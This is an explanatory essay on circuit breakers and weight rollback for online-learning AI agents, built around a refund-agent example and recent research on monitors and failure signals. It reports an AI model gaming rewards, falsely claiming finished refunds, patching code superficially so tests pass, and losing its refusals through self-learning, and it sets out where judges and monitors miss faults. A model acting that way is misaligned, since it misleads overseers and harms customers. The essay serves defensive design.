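# Circuit breakers and weight-drift rollback for AI agents that learn online

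## Agents that keep learning in use, and two ways to stop them

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions, such as answering a customer, editing a file or issuing a payment. Most agents stop learning before release. Developers train and test the model, and the numbers inside it then stay the same until the next release. Agents that use online learning keep changing those numbers as they work, based on their experience. This creates a safety problem because the agent keeps changing after it has passed its tests.

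Two automatic safeguards are available for agents that keep learning in use. A circuit breaker counts failures and suspends the agent once the count passes a threshold. A drift check measures how far the agent's learned weights have moved from a saved copy, and restores an earlier copy if they have moved too far. Both are attractive because they don't require any understanding of what the agent has learned, but this also causes most of their limits.

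### The update rule

Online learning is a loop. The agent acts, feedback comes back, and an update rule turns the feedback into a small change in the agent's learned parameters, meaning whichever numbers learning changes. In a neural network these are weights; a simpler agent may hold only a short table of estimates. A common update rule is the gradient step:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η ∇ℓ(τ, θₖ, r)

Here θₖ is the list of parameters after k updates, τ is the record of the agent's actions, and r is the reward, a number that scores those actions. The function ℓ is larger when the parameters make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Its gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction to change each parameter to increase ℓ, and the learning rate η scales the change.

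An imaginary shop has a refund agent that handles 1,000 requests a day. The agent updates its parameters every hour and saves a copy of them each time. If requests arrive evenly, each update uses about 42 requests, and the shop has 168 saved copies after a week. The agent's reward is 1 if the customer gives a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that this agent has a single parameter θ and grants a refund with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). It starts at θ = 0, where it grants half of all requests. Customers who get a refund press thumbs-up, and the others press nothing. Under the simplest gradient rule, each rewarded refund contributes 1 − p to the gradient and each refusal contributes nothing. With a learning rate of 0.01, the 21 refunds of the first hour add 0.01 × 21 × 0.5 = 0.105 to θ. This raises the grant rate from 50% to about 53%, which probably nobody would notice. The next hour starts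 from 53%, and after 24 hourly updates the agent grants about 87% of requests.

An agent with fixed weights cannot go wrong in this way, but it cannot improve either. In a middle case, the weights stay frozen but the agent writes down lessons and rereads them later. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark by the CLE Team, describes a learner as having parameters θ and a persistent state s outside them (notes, stored cases, reusable procedures). An update may change either or both. All 17 systems the team tested changed only s. The team's definition of online learning covers changes to either, as long as predictions, feedback and updates alternate. A check on weight drift needs a narrower definition that counts only changes to θ.

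Text memory can still change behaviour a great deal. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent distil written strategies from its own past work over three rounds. Its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) traces similar failures to harmless stored experience. Records of completed tasks made the agent more likely to act when it should have held back. Neither agent's weights changed, so a weight-drift check would have found no drift.

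### A language model that retrains while it works

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built the full loop for a language-model agent. The name stands for "continual learning as a service": the user's software talks to the model through an ordinary chat interface, and the learning goes on behind it. The large model stays frozen. What changes is a LoRA adapter, a comparatively small set of extra weights that modifies the model's output. One cycle runs like this:

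1. The agent handles a task with the current adapter.
2. A verifier (in the experiments, a Python program) checks the response against the rules for that task and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. The system stores the record and its reward in a replay buffer, which holds up to 512 of them.
3. Once the buffer holds at least 32 records, a training process on a second graphics processor draws 32 at random and takes a gradient step on the adapter. This takes 5 to 10 seconds, and the agent keeps serving in the meantime.
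4. The system loads the new adapter into the running model.
5. Records older than a set number of updates (25 or 50, depending on the training method) drop out of the buffer, because they describe the behaviour of a policy that has since changed.

The experiment gave Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, system prompts that each contained several rules. A second model then had up to three messages per task to trick it into breaking one. The 100 tasks were split into five blocks of 20. Without any learning, the model resisted in 27.2% of cases. A version that collected written feedback in its prompt did no better, at 24.1%. The best of three training methods reached 75.2%, by training the model to imitate the answers it gives after seeing the verifier's feedback. The 75.2% includes tasks the agent had already trained on. On blocks it had not yet seen, it averaged 61.2%, against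 28.3% for written feedback.

This is a large gain from very little data, but it comes from one small model on one kind of task, with a checker that applies explicit rules. Customer conversations have no such checker. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a judge model, which reads the user's reply or the tool's output and votes +1, −1 or 0 on the action before it. The trainer pushes new weights to the serving model at set boundaries. The personal-assistant experiments used simulated users. A judge's reading of a reply is much less reliable than a rule check, and an agent can learn just as readily from a misreading.

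The learning loop can also make the policy collapse. Fallah and colleagues report that this happened within one or two blocks (20 to 40 tasks) when learning rates were set too high. One training method did best when records stayed in the buffer for up to 25 updates and collapsed when the limit was 50. The researchers found workable settings by manual search before the main runs. If an operator's traffic changes after release, settings that worked before may stop working.

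### Why let a released agent learn at all

Freezing the weights is the simplest way to avoid these problems, but Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that it is a mistake for many systems. Their claim concerns what they call measurable deployment, where the agent is too limited in capacity or resources to reach an optimal policy but still receives a reward signal after release. In that setting, no fixed policy the agent can reach is best for every situation it will meet, so the best agent never stops adapting. The claim does not cover a checkers program that has provably solved the game.

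They name four sources of change after release. The agent's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes. The world changes for outside reasons, such as seasons or worn hardware. The agent's goals change when regulations or business priorities change. And the agent meets situations that no finite training phase covered. The refund agent would face all four: customers learn which requests it grants, Christmas arrives, the shop rewrites its returns policy, and someone asks for a refund on a product that did not exist last year.

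Two commercial cases support the argument for online learning. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day, gathers fresh data and retrains every 1.5 to 2 hours. It came to show 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders updates its value estimates from live results, and the company credits it with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. These figures come from the companies themselves. They are decent evidence that online learning improves commercial performance, but they provide little evidence about how it fails.

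Behdin and colleagues address the safety objection that developers can test a fixed policy exhaustively and catalogue its failures before release. They answer that fixed policies also degrade as the world changes, or else need human intervention, and that both carry risks. This seems right, but it doesn't show that learning is safer. A test result applies to one set of parameters, which an online learner replaces within hours. Behdin and colleagues also restrict their thesis to cases where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted", but much of the danger lies in signals that look trustworthy and aren't.

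Their advice is to monitor continually and to "maintain fallback policies that can be activated if the learner behaves unexpectedly". This advice doesn't specify what should count as unexpected, or who or what decides.

### What each safeguard does and leaves alone

Both are runtime safeguards, components outside the model that constrain an agent while it is in use. The argument for them is that training alone enforces nothing. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) contrasts statistical tendencies that fail silently with enforceable constraints whose violations can be observed. The argument is stronger for an agent that learns online, because its tendencies keep changing.

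The circuit breaker counts signs of bad outcomes, such as error codes or complaints, and cuts the agent off from its work when there are too many. The fallback may be a fixed rule, an older model, a person, or no action at all. For the refund agent, suppose that requests go to a queue for human staff. The breaker doesn't change the learned parameters, so if the fault lay in what the agent had learned, it will still be there when the agent resumes work.

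The drift check measures how far the agent's learned parameters have moved from a reference copy. If the distance grows too large, the system performs a rollback, which means it loads an earlier checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters, with or without the rest of the agent's state. A rollback can't reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as refunding money. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that some side effects are irreversible, and advises operators to identify the actions that cause them beforehand and control those actions more strictly. Rolling back only the parameters also leaves in place the agent's written notes, as well as the reward and the data that caused the drift.

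Both terms have other meanings, which causes some confusion. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses "rollback" for returning an agent's execution to an earlier point in its task and compensating for the steps already taken, which need not change the weights. "Circuit breaker" has two better-known uses. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) use it for a training method that reroutes the internal representations behind a model's harmful outputs, so nothing outside the model counts failures or suspends it. Stock exchanges use it for trading halts triggered by price rather than a count of failures, such as the 15-minute pause that US markets impose when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A single component can also serve as both circuit breaker and rollback mechanism.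 The "circuit-breaker" in *SOLAR* (2026), a controller for pretraining runs, restores the last safe checkpoint after a sudden spike in training loss.

### Four kinds of trouble

Some faults pass by themselves. In *SABLE* (2026), a system that uses language models to design analog circuits, an outage at a model provider aborted several runs, which completed normally once the service recovered. Similarly, if the refund agent's payment service goes down for twenty minutes, nothing is wrong with the agent and it only needs to pause.

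Bad learning is different, because the damage is in the parameters and outlasts the event that caused it. Even with honest feedback and a sensible reward, an update can damage something the reward does not measure. Shao and colleagues compared models before and after training on data the models had generated themselves, and every model became less safe. A computer-using agent that trained on tasks built around its own failures lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions. When the researchers checked two of the models every ten training steps, they found that safety declined gradually.

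Attackers can also poison the data an agent learns from. *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites earlier findings that as few as 100 adversarial examples can undo extensive safety training. The refund agent receives ten times that many requests in a day. This comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's power, because someone who fine-tunes a model directly picks every training example and its target, while a malicious customer controls only their own messages and ratings. But if the agent learns from those, the customer still has some influence over its weights.

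When the objective is wrong, learning works as designed but reinforces the wrong behavior. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that during live training, Cursor's coding model Composer found ways to avoid penalties without doing the task. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that learns to associate refunds with good feedback and starts offering them unasked. That agent learned through stored memory, but the one-parameter refund agent ends up behaving in much the same way through changes to its weights. As its grant rate rose from 50% to 87%, every refunded customer was pleased, no payment failed, and each update changed the rate by less than three percentage points.

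## How a failure-count circuit breaker works

The failure-count breaker comes from web services, where programs call each other over a network. A call to a broken service may hang until it times out, and a caller with too many hanging calls can run out of resources and fail as well. Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007) popularized the circuit breaker as a way to stop such failures from spreading. Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) gives a short working version in code. It wraps the risky call in an object that counts failures. After too many, the object returns an error immediately without making the call.

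*Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) describes an outage at the audiobook company Audible that a breaker could have prevented. A popular audiobook was missing some of its data, so requests for it returned an error. The mobile app treated the error as temporary and retried, then users retried too, and the repeated requests used up the available computing capacity. To keep the rest of the service running, a breaker would have had to block requests for that book alone, because a breaker on all audiobook requests would itself have caused an outage.

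### The state machine

A breaker has three states. In the closed state the agent works normally, in the open state the fallback handles everything, and in the half-open state the agent gets a trial action. In pseudocode:

```
state = CLOSED
failures = 0

for each request:
    if state == OPEN and cooldown has run out:
        state = HALF_OPEN

    if state == OPEN:
        send the request to the fallback
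    else:
        let the agent handle the request
        if the failure signal fires:
            failures = failures + 1
            if state == HALF_OPEN or failures >= K:
                state = OPEN
                restart the cooldown
        else:
            failures = 0
            state = CLOSED
```

K is the threshold, and the cooldown is the waiting time before a trial. Suppose the shop from the previous section sets K to 3 and the cooldown to 10 minutes. Its refund agent receives a request about every 86 seconds. If three requests in a row end in a payment error, the breaker trips, and the next six or seven requests go to human staff. The next request goes to the agent as a trial. If the payment works, the breaker closes and the count returns to zero. If it fails, staff take over for another 10 minutes.

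The breaker counts a failure only after the agent has acted, so at least K failures reach customers before the first trip. It also counts only the failures that the failure signal detects, and the signal may miss many. This version assumes that requests arrive one at a time. With parallel traffic, several requests could be allowed through as the trial action, so a working breaker also needs a limit on trials.

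Fowler's example breaker trips after five timeouts in a row. He suggests different thresholds for different errors, such as 10 for timeouts and 3 for failed connections, and says that staff should be able to trip or reset the breaker by hand. *Napkin Problem 11*, an essay based on experience with breakers at the shopping platform Shopify, says, "Your circuit breaker is almost certainly configured wrong." Its example has only a few settings (the time limit on a call, the number of failures, the length of the cooldown), but they interact, and it is hard to predict how changing one will affect the service.

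### Counting consecutive failures

The counter in the pseudocode returns to zero after every success, so the number of actions a faulty agent takes before it trips the breaker depends heavily on how often it fails. Assume that each action fails independently with probability p, and let Eₖ be the average number of actions needed to reach k failures in a row.

To get k failures in a row, the agent must first get k − 1, which takes Eₖ₋₁ actions on average. It then takes one more action. With probability p this fails and the breaker trips. With probability 1 − p it succeeds, and the whole count starts again:

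Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eₖ

Solving for Eₖ gives Eₖ = (Eₖ₋₁ + 1)/p. Since E₀ = 0, the average for k failures is 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pᵏ, and this sum equals

Eₖ = (p⁻ᵏ − 1)/(1 − p)

For k = 3 and p = 0.2, this is (125 − 1)/0.8 = 155 actions. One action in five fails, so the breaker trips after 31 failures on average. At p = 0.02, it trips after about 127,500 actions and 2,550 failures. The refund agent would trip the breaker in under four hours at the higher failure rate and in about four months at the lower one.

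A four-month delay is good if 2% is the agent's normal error rate, because false alarms are rare, but bad if every one of those 2,550 failures is a payment to a fraudster. The delay grows very quickly as the threshold rises. With Fowler's threshold of five, an agent that fails 20% of the time runs for 3,905 actions on average and fails 781 times before the breaker trips.

Real failures are rarely independent. The breaker trips sooner than the formula predicts when failures cluster, as in an outage, but it may never trip when they are spread out. If an agent repeatedly fails twice and then succeeds once, a breaker with K = 3 never trips, even though two thirds of the agent's actions fail. This can easily happen by accident. If each task consists of two database calls followed by a log entry, and the database goes down while the log still works, the count goes 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0 until the database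 recovers.

### Windows and budgets

A sliding window catches this pattern because it measures the share of failures among recent actions, regardless of their order. *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for many language-model agents running at once, uses a window of 20 requests. Its breaker opens when half of them are errors, waits 10 seconds, and then lets one trial request through. The agent that fails twice and succeeds once would trip it at the 20th action, when the window first fills and contains 14 failures.

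A window can also miss frequent failures. An agent that fails on exactly 9 of every 20 requests, evenly spaced, never reaches the threshold. For the refund agent, that would mean 450 failures a day. Independent failures at a rate of 20% rarely reach the threshold either, because only about one window in 385 contains ten or more. An operator could lower the threshold to 30%, but this would cause more false alarms. Many agents sending requests at once may fill a 20-request window within seconds, but the refund agent needs 29 minutes.

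The remaining option is a cumulative budget, a failure count that never resets. With a budget of 31, the breaker trips at the 31st failure, no matter how many actions succeed in between. This takes 31/p actions on average. At p = 0.2 that is 155 actions, the same as the three-in-a-row rule, but at p = 0.02 it is 1,550, compared with 127,500 for three-in-a-row.

| Counter | Independent failures, p = 0.2 | Independent failures, p = 0.02 | Two failures, one success, repeated |
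|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in a row | 155 actions on average | about 127,500 actions on average | never trips |
| 10 failures in the last 20 actions | rarely trips (1 window in 385) | practically never trips | trips at action 20 |
| 31 failures in total | 155 actions on average | 1,550 actions on average | trips at action 46 |

A budget is the only one of these counters that limits the total number of counted failures, but it eventually stops every agent that sometimes fails, including good ones. An agent with a normal error rate of 2% and 1,000 requests a day would use up its 31 failures in about a day and a half. Someone would then have to decide whether to renew the budget, and renewing it routinely without checking the agent would effectively remove the limit.

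A budget can also cover actions that don't count as failures. *Agent Mesh* (2026), a design for software that supervises agents as they delegate work, describes an agent that made 54 calls in a loop, all of them successful. An error-rate breaker had no errors to count, and the loop ended only because a person noticed it. A limit on the total number of calls would have stopped it. Many developers set such limits, but some forget. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a scan of 6,549 agent projects that found 68 looping failures in 47 of them, all without a firm limit on the repeated step. In one case, a planning program kept asking the language model for a plan until the answer was in a readable format, with no cap on retries, time or spending.

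### What changes when the component is an agent

In a web service, a breaker saves the caller from waiting and gives an overloaded service time to recover. HiveMind's breaker works the same way, holding back the agents' requests while the model service is returning errors. A breaker around the refund agent instead protects customers and the shop from the agent itself.

A wrong action by an agent can do more harm than a failed network call. A call that times out wastes a few seconds, and the caller can often repeat it safely, but a wrong refund costs money that the shop may not get back. Because the breaker trips only after K failures, the operator has to accept at least K harmful actions before it responds, and a value of K that suits network timeouts may be far too high for payments. Even K = 1 is too late for some actions, such as deleting a customer's account, which need a check beforehand.

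The half-open state has a similar problem. A failed trial call to a web service does little harm, but a trial refund pays out real money. A single trial also provides very little evidence, because an agent that fails 20% of the time will pass it 80% of the time. Even if the breaker requires five successes in a row, the same agent will still pass about a third of the time.

An overloaded server often recovers during the cooldown, when the breaker stops sending it work. But if the refund agent has learned to grant refunds it shouldn't, waiting ten minutes leaves its parameters unchanged. Suppose this fault makes 20% of its actions fail, the failure signal catches all of them, and nothing else changes. With K = 3 and a single trial, the agent runs for about 223 minutes before the breaker trips. It is then suspended for 12.5 minutes on average (ten for the first cooldown, plus a bit more because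 one trial in five fails) before the cycle repeats. Even when it works as designed, the breaker therefore keeps the agent away from customers only about 5% of the time.

Fowler's first version of the code has no half-open state. Once the breaker trips, it stays open until somebody resets it, like the breaker in a house. He describes automatic recovery as an improvement for software, which is true for outages. For a learned fault, the older version seems safer because it forces someone to find out what went wrong before the agent resumes. The breaker cannot tell an outage from a learned fault by counting failures. However, a second trip soon after recovery suggests a learned fault, so an operator could reasonably allow one automatic restart and require a manual reset after that.

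A trial also doesn't have to be a real action. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that some breakers decide whether to close by asking the service for a health report instead of sending it live requests. The nearest equivalent for the refund agent would be a rehearsal, in which staff could give it fifty recent requests and compare its decisions with the known correct outcomes, without paying anyone. This would give much better evidence than one live trial, but only about requests that resemble those fifty.

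### Partial failures

Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, makes a more basic objection in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* He describes a database split across three machines, which store names from A to H, I to R and S to Z. A convention for people called Aaron comes to town, and their sign-ups overload the A–H machine. If the breaker trips, Jane and Tracy, whose records are on the other two machines, lose a service that was working for them, and if it doesn't trip, it helps no one. Brooker writes that circuit breakers "are designed to turn partial failures into complete failures", whereas large systems are designed to fail in parts so that the rest can continue.

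The same thing can happen with an agent. If the refund agent mishandles only requests about one new product, a single breaker either suspends the agent for every customer or lets it keep mishandling those requests.

The usual solution is to set up several smaller breakers, and Meiklejohn and colleagues make the most detailed case for this. They surveyed existing breaker software and drew on experience at the delivery company DoorDash, whose platform consists of more than 500 services. In a simplified example, an order service creates, changes and cancels payments through one shared piece of code, and a developer puts a breaker on that code. When a bug makes cancellations fail, the breaker trips and customers can no longer place orders either. Giving each operation its own breaker prevents this, although it means duplicating code that programmers would normally share. DoorDash's own library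 keeps a separate count for each operation of each service.

For an agent, the natural divisions are tools and tasks. A separate breaker for each tool can also trip sooner. The refund agent initially grants half of all requests. If its payment service goes down, refusals still succeed because they involve no payment, and each one resets the count. For a breaker on the whole agent, p is 0.5, and the formula gives an average of 14 requests before three failures in a row. That takes about 20 minutes, so a 20-minute outage would be over by then. A breaker that counts only payment attempts trips at the third one, which takes six requests on average, or less than nine minutes. The agent can still refuse requests and answer questions while that breaker is open.

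Small breakers have less data, however. In a follow-up, *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022), Brooker simulated a service with 100 clients, each with its own breaker that estimated the failure rate from that client's calls. These breakers blocked only retries and let every first attempt through. They began to trip at about half the intended failure rate, because some clients saw more failures than average by chance. The early tripping got worse when Brooker divided the same traffic among 1,000 clients. If the shop split its 1,000 daily requests evenly among five task types, each breaker would need almost two and a half hours to fill a window of 20.

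Splitting a breaker into smaller ones has a further problem when the fault is in what the agent has learned. Two machines in a database can fail separately, but all of the agent's tasks share one set of parameters. An update that makes the agent careless about refunds may well make it careless about warranty claims too, and a breaker on refunds won't stop those. It probably makes sense to combine small breakers for tools and tasks, which respond to local faults, with a larger one that adds up failures across all of them. *Agent Mesh* has this kind of arrangement, with breakers at several levels from the whole run down to a single tool session, each with its own signal and budget.

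### Three recent designs for agents

Three systems from 2026 adapt the breaker to language-model agents in different ways. None of them updates the model's weights during use. Their evaluations also don't isolate the breaker's effect, so the systems are better evidence about how to build a breaker than about how much safety it adds.

*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) gives every tool its own breaker. The system represents the tools as a graph, with a weight for each connection, and a standard algorithm finds the route to the goal with the lowest total weight. If the payment provider Stripe fails, the system sets its weight to infinity, and the algorithm finds a route through another provider, Razorpay. In the half-open state, the system sends one trial request and sets the tool's weight high but finite. After a successful trial, the weight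 falls gradually over several calls, so the tool doesn't receive all of its old traffic at once.

Bholani tested the routing on 19 scenarios with simulated tools and a scripted stand-in for the language model. It handled all 19 correctly with 9 calls to the model. ReAct, a common design in which the model reasons before each step, also handled all 19 correctly but needed 123 calls. A hand-coded workflow failed in three scenarios without reporting an error. In one of these, the customer received a refund but no notification because email and text messages were both down. The tests used fixed costs, however, and Bholani says the three-state breaker is a proposal that the tests did not cover. The breaker is one in the original sense because it protects the agent from tools that stop working. The scenarios did not include a tool that returns wrong data.

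*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) protects the world from the agent by removing its access to tools in steps. It sorts tools into five levels of risk: reading, writing, running programs, using the network, and destructive operations such as deletion. When a checking component classifies an action as unsafe with enough confidence, the agent loses the riskiest level it still has. After four steps it can only read. If the checker flags instructions as planted by an attacker, the system also restores an earlier copy of the agent's files and memory. The agent regains one level after five safe actions in a row. A separate monitor tracks a window of 20 actions, and when more than 30% involve violations, it sends every later action to a stricter check.

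This addresses Brooker's objection in another way, because the agent can continue low-risk work after losing the dangerous tools. But the agent seems to regain its privileges too easily. The formula for consecutive failures also applies to successes, and an agent that acts safely 80% of the time needs only about ten actions on average to get five safe ones in a row. An agent restricted to reading also regains its privileges by reading, and five harmless file reads are weak evidence that it should be allowed to write again, let alone delete.

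Lin and colleagues tested the complete four-layer defence system on 200 tasks, with and without attacks. For a ReAct agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2 in its ordinary mode, the share of unsafe behaviour fell from 51.2% to 28.7%. A written safety policy in the prompt, with no other protection, lowered it to 40.7%. The most relevant agent here stores and refines skills as it works. Its unsafe share fell from 62.0% to 39.2%, but when attackers inserted false conversation history, it was still 56.0% with every layer active. In a setup where a second agent reviews each action, the completion rate dropped from 86.5% to 77.9%. The tools were simulated, and a language model judged most of the outcomes. The published figures are for all four layers together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the stepwise loss of privileges.

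The simplest of the three is in *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026), which describes an agent that plans and runs machine-learning experiments around the clock. If several cycles in a row produce errors or nothing useful, the wait before the next cycle grows exponentially, up to 30 minutes, to save money on model calls. Zhang ran the agent on four projects for more than 30 days and over 500 experiment cycles, at an average model cost of $0.08 a day, but doesn't report how often the longer waits occurred or how much they saved. Another safeguard in the same system, a mandatory short rehearsal before each training run, caught errors in 18% of planned experiments.

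A growing cooldown is a sensible response to a fault of unknown length because it keeps the wait short after a brief outage and limits wasted attempts during a long one. But because the cooldown is capped, the agent never stops retrying completely. If a cycle takes almost no time, a permanently broken agent still gets up to 48 attempts a day. These are cheap if each attempt wastes a few cents, but can be much more expensive if each one can issue a refund.

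## What counts as a failure

A circuit breaker counts failure signals, the observable events its operator has chosen to treat as failures. It doesn't measure harm, so if the refund agent pays a fraudster and the payment goes through, a breaker that counts payment errors records a success.

The delays in the previous section assumed that the signal catches every failure. Suppose instead that it catches 30% of them. An agent that fails on 20% of its actions then has an observed failure rate of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the formula for consecutive failures gives

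E₃ = (0.06⁻³ − 1)/(1 − 0.06) ≈ 4,924 actions

The refund agent takes almost five days to handle that many requests, and about 985 of them are real failures. With perfect detection, the breaker would have tripped after 155 actions and 31 failures. A cumulative budget of 31 detected failures is less affected by missed failures, and runs out after about 517 actions and 103 real failures.

This calculation assumes that actions fail independently, that every failure has an independent 30% chance of detection, and that successful actions never set off the signal. The second assumption is probably the least realistic, because a signal tends to detect some kinds of failure reliably and miss others entirely. If the detected 30% are all payment errors and the other 70% are refunds the agent shouldn't have granted, then repairing the payment service leaves an agent that still fails on 14% of requests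 and never trips the breaker.

### Error codes, schema checks and tests

Error codes are the easiest signal to collect, and they work well when a service is down, but they miss requests that a service answers wrongly. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but faulty queries to 15 public research databases. Eleven returned a success code with a wrong or incomplete result for at least one query. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, which made one count 691 times too large. In tests with seven open models, agents reported a wrong count in 74% of runs with such a silent fault.

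The proposed remedy is a consistency check. The software around the agent sends extra queries to test whether the records that meet a condition and the records that don't add up to the total. Suppose a customer has 12 orders, 3 of them returned, and the refund agent asks for the returned ones with a misspelled filter. The order system ignores the filter and answers 12. The software then asks for the orders that were not returned and gets 9, or 12 if the system ignores the filter again. Either way, the sum exceeds the total of 12.

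When the software withheld results that failed the check, 1.7% of answers were wrong, compared with 70.1% when it only warned the agents. The rate was lower mostly because agents whose results were withheld said they couldn't determine the count. A breaker could count these failed checks even though the error code indicates success. But somebody has to find a suitable rule for each kind of request, and no check like this shows whether a customer deserved a refund.

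The agent can also hide an error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a personal assistant, in continuous use since March 2026, whose language model turned errors into fluent, plausible text for the user. A breaker should therefore count errors where the tool reports them, before the model rewrites them.

A schema check tests whether an output has the right form, such as a refund record with an order number and an amount. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks with constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing output that breaks the schema. Without it, four of the models produced valid output on 78.6% to 92.9% of tasks. With it, all five reached 100%, but some of the content was still wrong. One task called for a web search and an email, and the smallest model made only the search,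 which the schema allowed. Another model wrote the email, but its entire text was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a schema made no difference to correctness in models whose tool calls were already well formed. Constrained decoding also makes the schema check useless as a failure signal, because the check can never fail and the breaker has nothing to count.

Tests check what an output does only in the cases someone thought to test. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave security-related programming tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running on GPT-4o-mini. In 170 of 1,030 runs, the code passed the functional checks but had a confirmed security flaw. One agent had to repair a program that let outsiders run commands on the machine. It added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous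 call in place, and the code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. A newer model might do better, but the same tests would still miss this kind of flaw.

Tests are better at catching faults that have happened before than new ones. The personal assistant in *When Errors Become Narratives* had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. In an audit of 15 incidents, the governance checks had prevented none, although they later blocked 87% of regressions. This is a particular problem for an online learner, because its next fault may be one that no earlier version had.

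### Complaints and model judges

Complaints come from the people affected, so they can reveal harm that no program checks for. But few people complain. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found that users of a coding assistant at Google rated only 0.6% of turns. *UXBench* (2026) counted 65 dislikes and 199 complaints in 40,000 sessions with AI assistants, but also found 10,337 cases of users repeating themselves.

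Suppose customers rate 0.6% of the refund agent's answers and are no more likely to rate a bad answer than a good one. If the agent fails on 20% of requests, it gets about one rated failure a day. A breaker that needs three failures in a row and counts unrated answers as successes would take nearly 1,600 years to trip. Real customers surely complain more when they lose money, but complaints are still much too rare for a counter that resets after every success.

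Indirect signs of dissatisfaction are more common. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the sentiment of each user's next message, which gave a positive or negative signal for about 8% of turns. But they point out that users can be annoyed by a correct answer or happy with one that is subtly wrong. The refund agent's customers complain about refusals even when they are correct, but not about refunds they didn't deserve. A breaker that counts complaints would therefore suspend a strict agent and leave an overgenerous one running.

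Operators can also have a second language model judge the agent's work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined cases where an agent claims to have done something it hasn't. One airline agent told a customer it had refunded $686, but the database had no record of the refund. Such false claims made up 45–48% of failures in simulated airline and retail service. Advani asked five judge models, using several prompts, to tell these claims apart from real successes. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges seemed to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

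These judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Still, a simple classifier based on word frequencies beat them. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the best judge found 13%, but half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. For the refund agent, it is easier to look up whether the payment exists.

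A judge's accuracy also depends on what it can read. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into the records of a scripted support desk. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged clean runs at the same rate because the faults didn't change the reply. When told to check every step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. Advani's judges could read whole conversations, however, so seeing the steps isn't always enough. Results also vary by task. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judge was 90.9% accurate.

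An accurate judgment of the agent's behavior is no use if it never reaches the circuit breaker. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a food-ordering agent whose built-in judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 test conversations. The automatic gate passed all 220 because it responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the gate reported none.

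False alarms cause the opposite problem. One judge in Dip and colleagues' study, which could see the results of the consistency check, flagged 82.4% of faulty runs but also 13.9% of clean ones. If a judge with these error rates fed the refund agent's breaker, and its errors were independent, three flags in a row would take about 64 actions for an agent that fails 20% of the time and about 330 for one that fails at the normal rate of 2%. With a perfect signal, the figures would be 155 and 127,500. The judge would trip the breaker sooner on the bad agent, but it would also suspend a normal one about every eight hours.

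At the 2% rate, only about one flag in nine is a real failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) also found that precision stays low when failures are rare, and it recommends using such monitors to decide which runs a person should review first. That is sensible, but a breaker is supposed to act before a person can review the run.

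### Comparing an agent with its peers

The remaining signal is whether an agent is doing worse than others with the same job. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of language-model agents that divide up tasks and review each other's work. The network uses this signal to find "gray failures", where an agent still responds in the right format but has become persistently worse at its tasks.

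A neighbour with the same abilities first scores each output three times between 0 and 1. If the median is 0.40 or lower, or the standard deviation is at least 0.55, two reviewers discuss the output. Three scores in this range can't have a standard deviation above about 0.58, so the second condition requires almost complete disagreement. If the reviewers' average score is also 0.40 or lower, they replace the output with a corrected one.

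A single bad score can be chance, so a slower detector decides whether the agent itself is faulty. It subtracts the agent's score from its healthy neighbours' recent average on the same type of work. The mean of the last eight such shortfalls is x̄, and the detector calculates

z = (x̄ − m) / max(m − p₂₅, 0.10)

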